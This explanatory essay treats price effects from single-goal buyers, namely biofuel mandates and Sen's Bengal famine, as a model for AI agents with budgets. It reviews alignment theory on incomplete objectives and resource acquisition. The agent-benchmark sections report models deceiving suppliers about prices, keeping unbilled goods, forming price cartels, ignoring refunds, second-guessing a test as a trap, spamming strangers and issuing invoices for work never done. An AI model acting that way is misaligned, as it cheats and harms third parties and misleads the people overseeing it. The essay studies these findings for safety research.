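# How single-goal systems can harm people through prices and competition for land

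## How a large buyer can hurt people it never deals with

The United States requires companies that refine or import its motor fuel to blend biofuel into it. Most of that biofuel is ethanol, which distillers make from corn. Distillers buy so much corn that they raise its price for other buyers, such as chicken farmers, cereal makers and foreign importers. Farmers respond by planting more corn, some of it on land that would otherwise have grown soybeans, so other crops become more expensive too. As a result, families pay more for eggs and tortillas, even if they have never bought ethanol and don't own a car.

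The price rise leaves the family with everything it had before, but its money now buys less. Nobody in that chain has robbed the family, as a thief would by emptying its grain store, and a price rise does no physical damage that a chemist could trace, as a distillery does when it fouls a river. Somebody else, in this case often a farmer, receives the extra money the family pays. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect that reaches third parties only through a change in prices. They have long argued over whether it counts as harm at all.

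A large buyer with a narrow aim can hurt people it never deals with, even without malice or mistakes. Single-objective optimisation means pushing one measured quantity as far as possible and giving no weight to anything else, including other people's grocery bills. The quantity might be gallons of biofuel, coins, or tasks that software completes. One worry about AI systems with money to spend is that they would act this way at scale. Direct evidence on that is thin, but economists have spent two decades measuring and arguing over how biofuel laws affected food. Those laws are human policy, not AI, but they are the best-documented case of the mechanism.

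### How far the price moves

How much a large purchase hurts other buyers depends mostly on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by 1%. If sellers supply 0.2% more corn when the price rises by 1%, the supply elasticity is 0.2. If buyers purchase 0.1% less after the same rise, the demand elasticity is 0.1 (strictly minus 0.1, but both are treated as positive here for simplicity).

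Suppose a newcomer wants 3% of all the corn on the market. That corn has to come from somewhere. Either growers produce more or the existing users make do with less, and it takes a higher price to bring about either. A rise of P percent draws out extra supply equal to P times the supply elasticity, and frees corn from other users equal to P times the demand elasticity. The price stops climbing once the two together fill the newcomer's order. Rearranged, that gives a rule of thumb:

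**percentage price rise = (new demand as a percentage of the market) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

If the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and that of demand is 0.1, buying 3% of the market raises the price by 10% (3 ÷ 0.3). Growers supply two of the three percentage points, and other users give up the third. In a market where producers can expand easily and customers have substitutes, with elasticities of 1.5 and 0.5, the same purchase raises the price by only 1.5% (3 ÷ 2). Measured elasticities for staple grains are closer to the first pair.

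A household in the first market that used to spend $100 a month on the good and cuts back by the average 1% now spends about $109 for slightly less of it. But well-off households barely change how much they eat when grain gets more expensive, so most of that 1% reduction has to come from people who cannot afford the new price.

The rule is rough because it assumes that nothing else changes and that the elasticities are fixed. Elasticities grow with time. Farmers cannot add acres until the next planting season, so the price jump is largest at first and then partly fades. The rule also works only when the buyer's share of the market is small. For a buyer who takes 30% of the first market, it gives a 100% price rise, while a fuller calculation that holds the elasticities constant gives about 160%.

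The trickiest term is "new demand", because demand is new only in comparison with a counterfactual, also called the baseline, which is the estimated world without the buyer, policy or system under study. Attribution means using that comparison to assign a share of an observed change to one cause. Corn prices also move with droughts, oil prices and harvests abroad, so a chart of corn getting more expensive after a biofuel law passed cannot show how much of the rise was due to the law. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to construct it, and much of the biofuel dispute is about how they do that.

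### Three kinds of buyer

The arithmetic so far is for a newcomer whose order stays the same whatever the price. Real buyers respond to rising prices in different ways, and the harm to everyone else depends on how they respond.

A mandate requires buyers to purchase a set quantity at any price. If the price of corn doubles, they must still buy the same amount, so the whole adjustment has to come from growers producing more or other users buying less.

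A maximiser with a budget buys as much as its money allows. As the price rises, the same money buys slightly less, but this does little to limit the increase. A budget that would have bought 3% of the first market at the old price still raises that price by about 9%. Whether the budget can grow matters far more. If each purchase earns money that goes into further purchases, the price must rise until buying is no longer profitable.

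An ordinary firm stops buying when it can no longer profit from it. Suppose buying more corn is unprofitable for the firm once the price has risen 5%. In the first market, a 5% rise frees only 1.5% of the supply, so the firm gets half of what it wanted and the price rises no further. The firm's profit motive gives other buyers some protection, but the protection is weak if the firm can still make money at prices that poor households can't afford.

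Biofuel mandates come closest to the fixed order, while Bitcoin mining is more of a mixture. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose network pays new coins to computers that win a guessing contest, which uses electricity. Each miner is an ordinary firm that switches off its machines when the power bill exceeds the value of the coins. But the network pays out the same number of coins however much electricity the miners use, so people keep adding machines until costs take up most of the reward. Together, the miners behave like a single buyer whose budget rises and falls with the coin's price.

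AI data centres also belong to firms, so over several years their owners should stop building new ones if they expect no return. In the short run, data centres look more like buyers under a mandate, who keep buying when prices rise. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a building full of expensive chips, so a rise in power prices that would shut down a mine hardly changes a data centre's plans.

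We can learn only a little from these cases about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. A data centre draws power because of its owners' investment plan, and would draw the same power if its software had no goals. A closer match is an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as purchases, over many steps to reach a goal. An agent given an account and told to acquire as much of something as it can is a maximiser with a budget. But the rule of thumb starts from a buyer's share of the market, and an agent with a few thousand dollars has almost no share of the market for any staple. Large budgets, or many agents buying the same thing at once, would change that. The biofuel case is also unusually easy to study because the government publishes the quantities in advance, while an agent's purchases might leave no such record.

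### The Renewable Fuel Standard

Congress created the American mandate, the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS), in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 and enlarged it in 2007. The law called for 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 36 billion in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025) reports that from 2014 to 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, used its waiver powers to set the total below the figure in the law, mainly because producers made too little "advanced" biofuel. This category has to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least half. Conventional biofuel, which in practice means corn ethanol, has met most of the requirement throughout.

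Refiners comply by giving EPA tradable credits in proportion to their own fuel sales. Each gallon of qualifying fuel comes with a credit, which the blender detaches when mixing the fuel into gasoline or diesel. Refiners can trade spare credits or keep them for the following year, and one that falls short can carry the deficit for a year. Each refiner is therefore an ordinary profit-seeking firm, free to choose the cheapest way to comply, but the total requirement is rigid. When corn gets expensive and ethanol less profitable, refiners bid up the price of credits until somebody finds it worthwhile to make the missing gallons.

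Since 2023 EPA has set the volumes itself. In March 2026 it set the volumes for 2026 and 2027 at the "highest levels in program history" (EPA, 2026). EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) lists totals of 26.81 billion credits for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027, including about a billion a year to make up for refineries it had earlier excused. These are the highest volumes EPA has actually required, although the 36 billion in the statute was higher. A gallon of biomass-based diesel, which holds more energy than ethanol, counts for 1.6 credits, so credits are not exactly equivalent to gallons.

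Very little of the increase comes from corn. EPA (2026) kept the implied amount of conventional biofuel at 15 billion gallons a year, the same as in the law's tables for 2015 to 2022, and conceded that supply will probably fall short of that. Advanced fuels can fill the gap, and the agency expects the growth to come mainly from soybean oil. It estimates that the production and use of biodiesel and renewable diesel must rise by more than 60% from 2025 levels. The new pressure in 2026 and 2027 therefore falls mostly on cooking oil, while the pressure on corn comes from demand that the programme and the fuel market had already created.

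Corn use for ethanol grew quickly, from 1.6 billion bushels in the 2005–06 season to 3.7 billion in 2008–09, with 4.3 billion projected for the season after, according to *Alternative 2010 corn production scenarios and policy implications* from farmdoc at the University of Illinois. Growth then slowed, because nearly all American gasoline already contained 10% ethanol and drivers were not buying more gasoline. For 2026–27, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecasts that ethanol will use 5.65 billion bushels of a 15.9-billion-bushel crop, according to AgriNews' *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks* (2026). At this year's yields, growing that much corn for ethanol takes about 31 million acres, an area close to the size of England.

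Those bushels are 36% of the crop and 44% of the corn used in the United States. Ates (2024), in *Corn-based ethanol production in the United States has plateaued in recent years*, put ethanol's share at over 40%, probably meaning its share of domestic use. These percentages overstate what the food system loses, because distilling leaves a protein-rich residue, distillers grains, that farmers feed to livestock. Net of this feed, ethanol took 9.5% of all corn use in 2005–06 and a projected 22% in 2009–10, according to farmdoc's figures. In both seasons, about a third of the corn used for ethanol returned as feed. If that proportion still holds, ethanol's net share today is a little under a quarter of all corn use.

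The last two harvests offer a rough check on how much this demand responds to price. Bond, Ramsey and Huang (2026), in *Feed Outlook*, reported a record American crop of 17.0 billion bushels for 2025–26, and Feed & Grain puts that season's ethanol use at 5.55 billion. The next crop is more than 6% smaller, yet the forecast for ethanol use is about 2% higher. In an early forecast for the smaller crop, USDA (2026) cut animal feed use by about 3% because supplies were lower, but left ethanol use flat because it expected gasoline consumption and exports to hardly change. This is the pattern to expect from a buyer who ignores the price, although these are forecasts, and grain left over from the record year softened the shortfall.

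The law is less tied to a single goal than its credit system is. When EPA sets volumes, it must analyse several factors, including food prices and the supply of farm commodities. It can also excuse small refineries that plead hardship, and for 2025 it excused 29 of them from 1.76 billion credits. That was 770 million more credits than EPA had expected to excuse, and in October 2026 it proposed adding those 770 million to the obligations for 2026 and 2027, as AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026) reported. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition, a lobby group for refiners, objected that ethanol blending held steady when EPA excused refineries in 2018 without adding the credits back later. The group has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, refiners were blending ethanol that year for reasons other than the mandate.

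EPA's own researchers have moved somewhat towards that view. Their third report to Congress on biofuels and the environment included what EPA described as a new attribution analysis, meant to separate the programme's effects from other drivers of biofuel use. According to *EPA publishes third RFS impact report* (Voegele, 2025), the researchers concluded that the effect varied over time and that the RFS had a "modest positive effect" on production and consumption. Oil prices and tax incentives also affect how much ethanol refiners want, and some of the distilleries would have been built without the law.

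The mandate's effect on prices depends on how much of the ethanol exists because of it. Corn trades on a world market, and American ethanol uses roughly 6% of the world's coarse grain, the group that includes corn, barley and sorghum, after subtracting the returned feed. If the mandate is responsible for the whole 6%, the rule of thumb, with the low elasticities from the first example, gives a 20% rise in the world price. If only a tenth of that ethanol exists because of the mandate, the increase is 2%.

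## Why a system with one goal uses up what the goal leaves out: theory and laboratory tests

A refiner complies with the ethanol mandate by handing over enough credits, whatever the price of tortillas. AI safety researchers study a general version of this problem, in which a system is rewarded for only some of the things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, such a system must eventually leave people worse off than they were before it started.

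### A theorem about incomplete goals

In their model, a person cares about several things, and a robot (their word for any AI system) changes the world on the person's behalf. One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. All four compete for the same limited attention and screen space, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designers can include only some of the four in the robot's score, perhaps because well-being is hard to measure. The robot then raises its score step by step for as long as it can.

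An example with two goods shows what goes wrong. Suppose the goods, in amounts x and y, share ten units of a resource, so x + y = 10. Welfare is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before. The robot is scored only on x.

| x (the score) | y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
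| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

A robot that starts at 2 and 8 looks like a success at first, because score and welfare rise together until the split is even. After that, the score keeps rising but welfare falls. Between 5 and 9.9, the score nearly doubles while welfare drops from 3.22 to about −0.01. The last step in the table raises the score by only 1% but lowers welfare by more than the entire earlier decline.

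The same reasoning applies in general. If the robot stops making changes, everything its score omits must have fallen to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still raise its score by trading some of an omitted good for more of a scored one.

The harm depends on how low the omitted goods can fall and how much people need them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every good adds to welfare and uses up some of the resource, and that a large enough change to the world in any direction would be either impossible or very bad for people. (Formally, the set of feasible states with welfare at or above any given level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) For any level of welfare, however low, a robot that pursues an incomplete score to its limit will push welfare to that level or below, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition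 fails, the robot can push some incomplete score to its limit while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Changing the example shows why the conditions matter. If people regarded x and y as interchangeable, welfare would be x + y, which stays at 10 however the robot divides the resource. If the original welfare formula held but a law kept y from falling below 2.5, a robot starting at x = 2 and y = 8 would finish at x = 7.5 and y = 2.5, where welfare is 2.93, slightly higher than at the start.

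Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot hold everything outside its score constant. This prevents the damage, but in the two-good example it also prevents any progress, because the robot can get more x only by taking some y. It helps only where part of the resource is idle or the score covers several goods that the robot can trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

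The other remedy is to keep revising the score. At regular intervals, the person checks the results and either writes a new score or switches the robot off. Each new score should cover the goods for which one more unit of the resource would add the most welfare. In the example, the person would reward x up to 5 and then stop. Revising the score guarantees improvement only if the robot acts slowly relative to how often the person checks, and wastes nothing it takes. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of y to gain a little x, so if waste is possible, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Under some further assumptions, using both remedies leads to the best achievable outcome.

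### What prices and owners change

The theorem assumes one person who both sets the goal and suffers from it. A family that pays more for eggs did not set the system's goal. The mathematics still applies if "welfare" means the welfare of everyone who uses the resource, but then nobody in the model is responsible for noticing the damage and changing the score. People who gain from the score may be content with it long after it has begun to hurt others.

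The model also has no prices. The robot moves resources from y to x without paying for them, whereas a buyer has to pay, and pays more as they get scarcer. Suppose households spend $100 a month on the ten units whatever the price, and a single-goal buyer enters the market. If the buyer also spends $100 a month, the two sides get five units each at $20 a unit. To get 9.9 units, the buyer has to spend $9,900, which is 99 times as much for not quite twice the goods, and the price rises to $1,000 a unit. A limited budget will usually stop a buyer well before the bottom rows of the table.

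Owners can also refuse to sell. A household that owns five units and needs them can keep them, or hold out for a payment that leaves it better off. Neither protection helps much when people own none of the resource and have little money. The next section is about them.

### Why most goals make resources useful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot already controls the shared resource. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable enough system would seek out resources whatever its goal was. Almost anything a system might do takes matter, energy, space and time, and having more of these lets it do more or makes it more likely to succeed. A system that picks actions purely by how much they help its goal will therefore tend to acquire resources, unless its designers give it some reason not to. Even a robot built to play chess, Omohundro's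 example, would have a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would help it win.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in 2003: a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The machine would harm people without any hostility towards them, because it could use their land and the atoms in their bodies for paperclips. Bostrom later argued that even a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep consuming resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly.

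A small mistake in the score can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can stop at a useful intermediate stage, such as once it has gathered supplies, or go on to its real goal. The system gets a large reward for reaching the goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state with no reward. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate stage even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the system gets the highest average score by staying there forever. A paperclip machine that got a little credit for each roll of wire in stock might hoard wire and make no paperclips.

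Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to Bostrom in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his model, resources go to whoever has the power to take them. To gain more power, a paperclip machine has to create or switch on another AI that specialises in gaining it. But that AI would have its own goal, and the paperclip machine would be no better able to control it than humans are to control the paperclip machine. Because the specialist might take all the wire, the paperclip machine leaves it switched off.

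Gans's argument works only if gaining power requires a separate system with separate aims, and if the paperclip machine, like its makers, cannot solve the control problem. A machine that can improve itself without changing its goal has no such reason to avoid gaining power. Gans is also concerned with seizing resources by force. An agent with a bank account can buy what it needs, so his argument gives little reassurance about harm through prices.

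### Can a law or an industry be an optimiser?

The ethanol mandate differs from a paperclip machine in several ways. A true maximiser of ethanol would look for ways to make more of it, but the Renewable Fuel Standard requires only a set total quantity. A refiner that blends more than it owes can sell or save the spare credits, but that reward fades once the industry as a whole has met the requirement. If somebody blocks one route to compliance, refiners look for the next cheapest one or ask to be excused.

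The law's volumes have grown because people in government raised them, while farmers and biofuel producers lobbied for increases. EPA periodically resets the volumes, which looks rather like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the score. But that remedy works only if whoever revises the score can see what is happening to welfare and wants to protect it. EPA's information arrives late and is disputed, and the agency has to balance the interests of several groups.

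An industry comes closer to being an optimiser, since its firms push one number, profit, as high as they can. Profit leaves out damage that has no price and the needs of people who cannot afford to bid, but it includes the price of corn, so a distillery cuts back when corn gets too expensive. The mandate weakens even that restraint. The biofuel evidence can therefore show what happens when a large buyer mostly ignores the price, but not how a machine that searched for new ways to obtain corn would behave.

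### Testing whether AI agents show restraint

Researchers have begun to test agents directly, mostly by letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act over many steps. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether such models can balance several aims. They used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. In one task, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or several quantities near a target, as a body does with temperature. Another task offered several goals with diminishing returns, much like ln x + ln y, so the best strategy was to spread effort among them.

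The models often played well for many steps, then either pushed quantities past their targets or stopped balancing their goals and put everything into one. This failure differs from the one in the theorem, because the instructions covered every goal and the models still ended up maximising one of them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone does not explain the errors, since they had a consistent direction. But they also found models imitating their own earlier moves, and such repetition could produce some of the same runaway behaviour without any tendency to maximise. Both models are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

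In BioBlue, a model that overdoes something lowers only its own score. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has several agents share a resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they take much more, the stock shrinks, and below five tons it collapses permanently. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with pasture and the other with clean river water.

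Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models and ran each version five times. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Most of the others never did so, and the smallest models used up the resource in the first month. The models that failed seemed unable to predict how their catches would affect the group later. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a simple addition to the instructions that helped a lot, which told each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Conversation between agents also helped, cutting overuse by 21%.

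In one variation, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3% of runs, and the average agent's total harvest fell from 66 units to 34.8. An index of how equally the agents shared the harvest, where 100 means equal shares, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The experiment shows how much one such agent can harm the rest, but not how often its greed would arise unprompted, because the researchers built that greed into its instructions.

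Even so, the damage in GovSim is physical. The newcomer takes fish out of the lake, leaving fewer for the others to catch. Nobody buys fish, so no price can rise and make the newcomer slow down, or make fish too expensive for a poor family.

### Agents that run businesses

Prices do appear in simulated businesses, where an agent buys stock and sells it to customers. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave a model a vending machine to run. The early results were often chaotic. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock before its orders had arrived, then treated the system as broken. It announced that it was closing the business and later complained about the fees it was still paying.

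Andon Labs has since made the test harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers on the internet and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", which makes the test a good example of single-objective optimisation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's two GPT-6 models did best, with Astra averaging $15,515 over six runs and Sol $14,428. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5, though newer than Opus 5, made only $9,235.

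Some of that money came from deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as prices it used to pay. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

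In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep prices up, in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The agreements were not very reliable. In one game, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14.

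A system told to maximise its balance may neglect obligations that only reduce it, such as refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Its reasoning in one run was that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same goal, paid out $655 and still won. A model's behaviour therefore depends on its training as well as its goal, and treating people badly is not always the most profitable strategy.

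Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 after treating supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price elasticity, a reference price and a basic level of sales. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

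Those discounts limit what the simulation can show. An agent that orders more soda pays less per can, as a small shopkeeper would in reality, but a very large buyer of a scarce staple pushes up the price for everyone else. The cartels could also raise prices, but only for the agents' own customers, and Andon Labs scores the sellers' balances.

Other business simulations use similar scores. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which covers up to four online stores, is one of a family of tests that judge an agent by its accumulated balance. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several more from 2026, for online shops and a supermarket, and notes that such tests evaluate a business mainly by its accumulated economic outcome. Training a model to do well on these tests would give it the kind of incomplete score that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about.

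### Agents with real money

Two experiments in late 2026 tested agents outside the simulator. In one, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). In 72 hours the agents earned nothing, but they sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431. Most of the billing came from Qwen 3.8, which, after email providers blocked its messages, began sending invoices for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unsolicited mail. The experimenters cancelled the invoices immediately. The agents bothered people who had no dealings with them, but they did so directly, by writing to them.

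*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which banned unsolicited contact. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from November 30. All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, and together they made twelve sales. Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, and made no sales.

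Three days is a short time to build a business, and the results may differ in a year. For now, agents with budgets this small are far from able to affect a market price.

### Agents that shop for people

Agents also buy things for consumers, and one test of this comes closer to measuring who gains and loses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents order meals or hire contractors for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but only if the order includes everything they asked for. Bansal and colleagues set that value at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of the gains from all completed purchases.

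When the software gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total welfare. With a hundred search results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

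A shopping agent here can waste its own customer's money, but the welfare total does not count the loss to a bystander who finds the restaurant more expensive because agents have filled it. The researchers draw menu prices from preset ranges, so starting prices do not depend on how much the agents want to buy. Bansal and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of agents colluded. Collusion can raise prices, but those experiments concern what sellers charge and provide little evidence about a buyer that outbids other people.

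None of the tests described here measures harm to third parties through prices. A test that did would need a limited stock of some necessity, a price that rises when the stock runs short, and simulated households with different incomes who never deal with the agent. The experimenters could give the agent a large budget and a single goal, and measure what the poorest households could still buy. They could also run the same market without the agent to see the counterfactual, which nobody studying the ethanol mandate has been able to observe.

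## When being outbid is a harm: economic theory from famines to competition with machines

When distillers push up the price of corn, a family pays more for eggs and a farmer earns more for grain. Many economists would say this wastes nothing, because the money has only changed hands. The classic statement of that view is Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954). Lee and Zeckhauser's *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) explains that Scitovsky showed such price effects, called pecuniary externalities, do not stop a competitive economy from reaching an efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The result requires that everyone treats prices as given and that a market exists for everything people might want to trade, including insurance against every risk.

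As a rule of thumb, buying 3% of the corn supply raises the price by 10%. Suppose the old buyers took 100 bushels at $1 each, and a newcomer then buys three bushels, raising the price to $1.10. The old buyers now purchase 99 bushels and pay 10 cents more for each, which costs them $9.90. They also lose about 5 cents on the bushel they gave up, since it was worth slightly more to them than the dollar they used to pay. The growers earn an extra 10 cents on each of the original 100 bushels and make about 5 cents' profit on each of two additional ones. In total, the growers gain about $10.10 and the old buyers lose about $9.95.

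All this assumes that the newcomer's corn is worth the $3.30 it cost. People spending their own money rarely pay more for something than it is worth to them. But a refiner that buys ethanol only because the law requires it might well pay more than it is worth, and so might an AI agent that spends its owner's money on a goal that omits most of what the owner values. In those cases the purchase destroys value as well as transferring money.

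### When gains and losses stop cancelling

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, devised a test for hidden waste in a market. If a government could impose a small tax or subsidy, fully compensate everyone who loses by it, and still have money left over, the market was wasting something before.

In their model, the effects of price changes cancel, much as in the corn example. People and firms have already made their best choices, so small adjustments cost them almost nothing, and whatever buyers lose on the price, sellers gain. Starting from a market without taxes, this leaves:

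**money left over = extra profit from non-price changes − extra income households need because of non-price changes**

The non-price changes are in things like pollution or the average quality of goods, which affect people directly. If the tax changes nothing of that kind, both terms are zero and the government cannot improve on the market.

But prices themselves alter many of these things. Greenwald and Stiglitz give the example of a market where buyers know only the average quality of what is on sale, as when employers hire from a pool of workers they cannot tell apart. A change in price brings some sellers in and drives others out, so the average quality changes for every buyer. Here, any small tax that raises average quality leaves money over. Monopolies and existing taxes can also turn a price change into a real loss. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that when information is imperfect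 or some markets are missing, which is true of practically every real economy, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. They do not consider whether a government could get such a tax adopted.

Lee Hsien Loong and Richard Zeckhauser worked through a case with no insurance. Two equal groups each produce a different good, and everyone wants both goods. There are two equally likely kinds of year, and each group is twice as productive in one kind, which differs between the groups. People must divide their effort between the two before they know which kind of year is coming. Left to themselves, they spread their effort to limit the risk, and each group reaches an expected welfare of 1.2091. If everyone put slightly more effort into their own better year, both groups would reach 1.2106.

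They miss this gain because of a price effect. When one group produces more in its good year, its product gets cheaper just when the other group is poorest. The lower price helps the other group as an insurance payment would, but no individual producer can move the price, so nobody takes the benefit into account.

The improvement is only about a tenth of one percent, and in a second example people take too much risk instead of too little. So the theory shows that price effects can be wasteful, but gives no reason to assume the waste is large. Still, the missing market is realistic, since poor households can rarely buy insurance against a doubling in the price of their food.

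Efficiency is also a weak standard, because it counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. Suppose a household has $100 a month and needs $60 worth of grain. If the price of grain rises by 20%, the grain costs $72 and the household gives up something else. If the price rises by 70%, it costs $102, and the household goes hungry even if it spends everything on food. The sellers may gain exactly as much as the household loses. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's test the government compensates the losers, but in most markets nobody does.

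Losing an auction is not usually a harm that anyone needs to prevent. A collector outbid for a painting, for example, keeps the money. The case for calling a price rise a harm is much stronger when people need the good to survive and nobody compensates them for their loss.

### Sen's theory of entitlement

The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine around this problem. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) argues that people can starve even when there is enough food for everyone, because access to food depends on each person's entitlement, meaning the goods they can command. In a market economy, people acquire entitlements by trading what they own, producing things, selling their labour, and receiving gifts or inheritances. State benefits add to these entitlements and taxes reduce them.

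Sen uses the term "exchange entitlement" for all the combinations of goods a person could get in exchange for what they own, including their labour. If none of these combinations includes enough food, the person will starve unless somebody offers charity. This can happen because a labourer loses a job or because the harvest fails and food gets expensive. It can also happen when the food supply hasn't changed, if other people get richer and buy more food.

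The theory explains why equally poor people can face very different risks. A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for a share of the crop, can eat that share whatever rice costs. A farm labourer on a fixed money wage, a barber and a rickshaw puller all have to buy rice at the market price. The labourer's wage offers little protection when the price of food triples, though it may look like the safer income in ordinary years. Sen attributes the absence of famine in rich countries to social security, without which many people there would have very little to exchange for food when they lost their jobs.

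Sen uses "entitlement" to mean what the rules of ownership allow people to have, not what they deserve. On this account, a famine can happen without anyone breaking the law or taking another person's property.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. Estimates of deaths range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Using the inquiry's data, Sen calculated that the rice supply was only about 5% below the average for the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. When he added wheat, allowed for population growth and left out the extra imports that arrived late in the year, he found that Bengal still had nearly 7% more grain per person than in 1941.

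What had changed was how much food a labourer's wage could buy:

| Year | Farm wage | Food price | Food a wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940–41 | 110 | 109 | 101 |
| 1941–42 | 115 | 160 | 72 |
| 1942–43 | 125 | 385 | 32 |

The official figures behind this table pair wages and prices from slightly different months, so Sen also looked up local records. Around the town of Bolpur in May 1943, a day's unskilled work bought 24% as much rice as in December 1941. That summer a barber had to give more than five haircuts for the rice that one haircut used to buy.

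Sen traced the first part of the price rise, up to early 1943, to wartime demand. The authorities spent heavily on military construction and printed money to pay for much of it. Many people in the war economy earned much more as a result, but farm wages lagged far behind prices. In Calcutta, the provincial capital and a centre of war production, government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. Attempts to buy rice at controlled prices failed, and when purchases in the countryside resumed at market prices in March 1943, prices there rose very sharply. A buyer who has promised to feed a city, much like a refiner under a mandate, has to get the grain whatever it costs.

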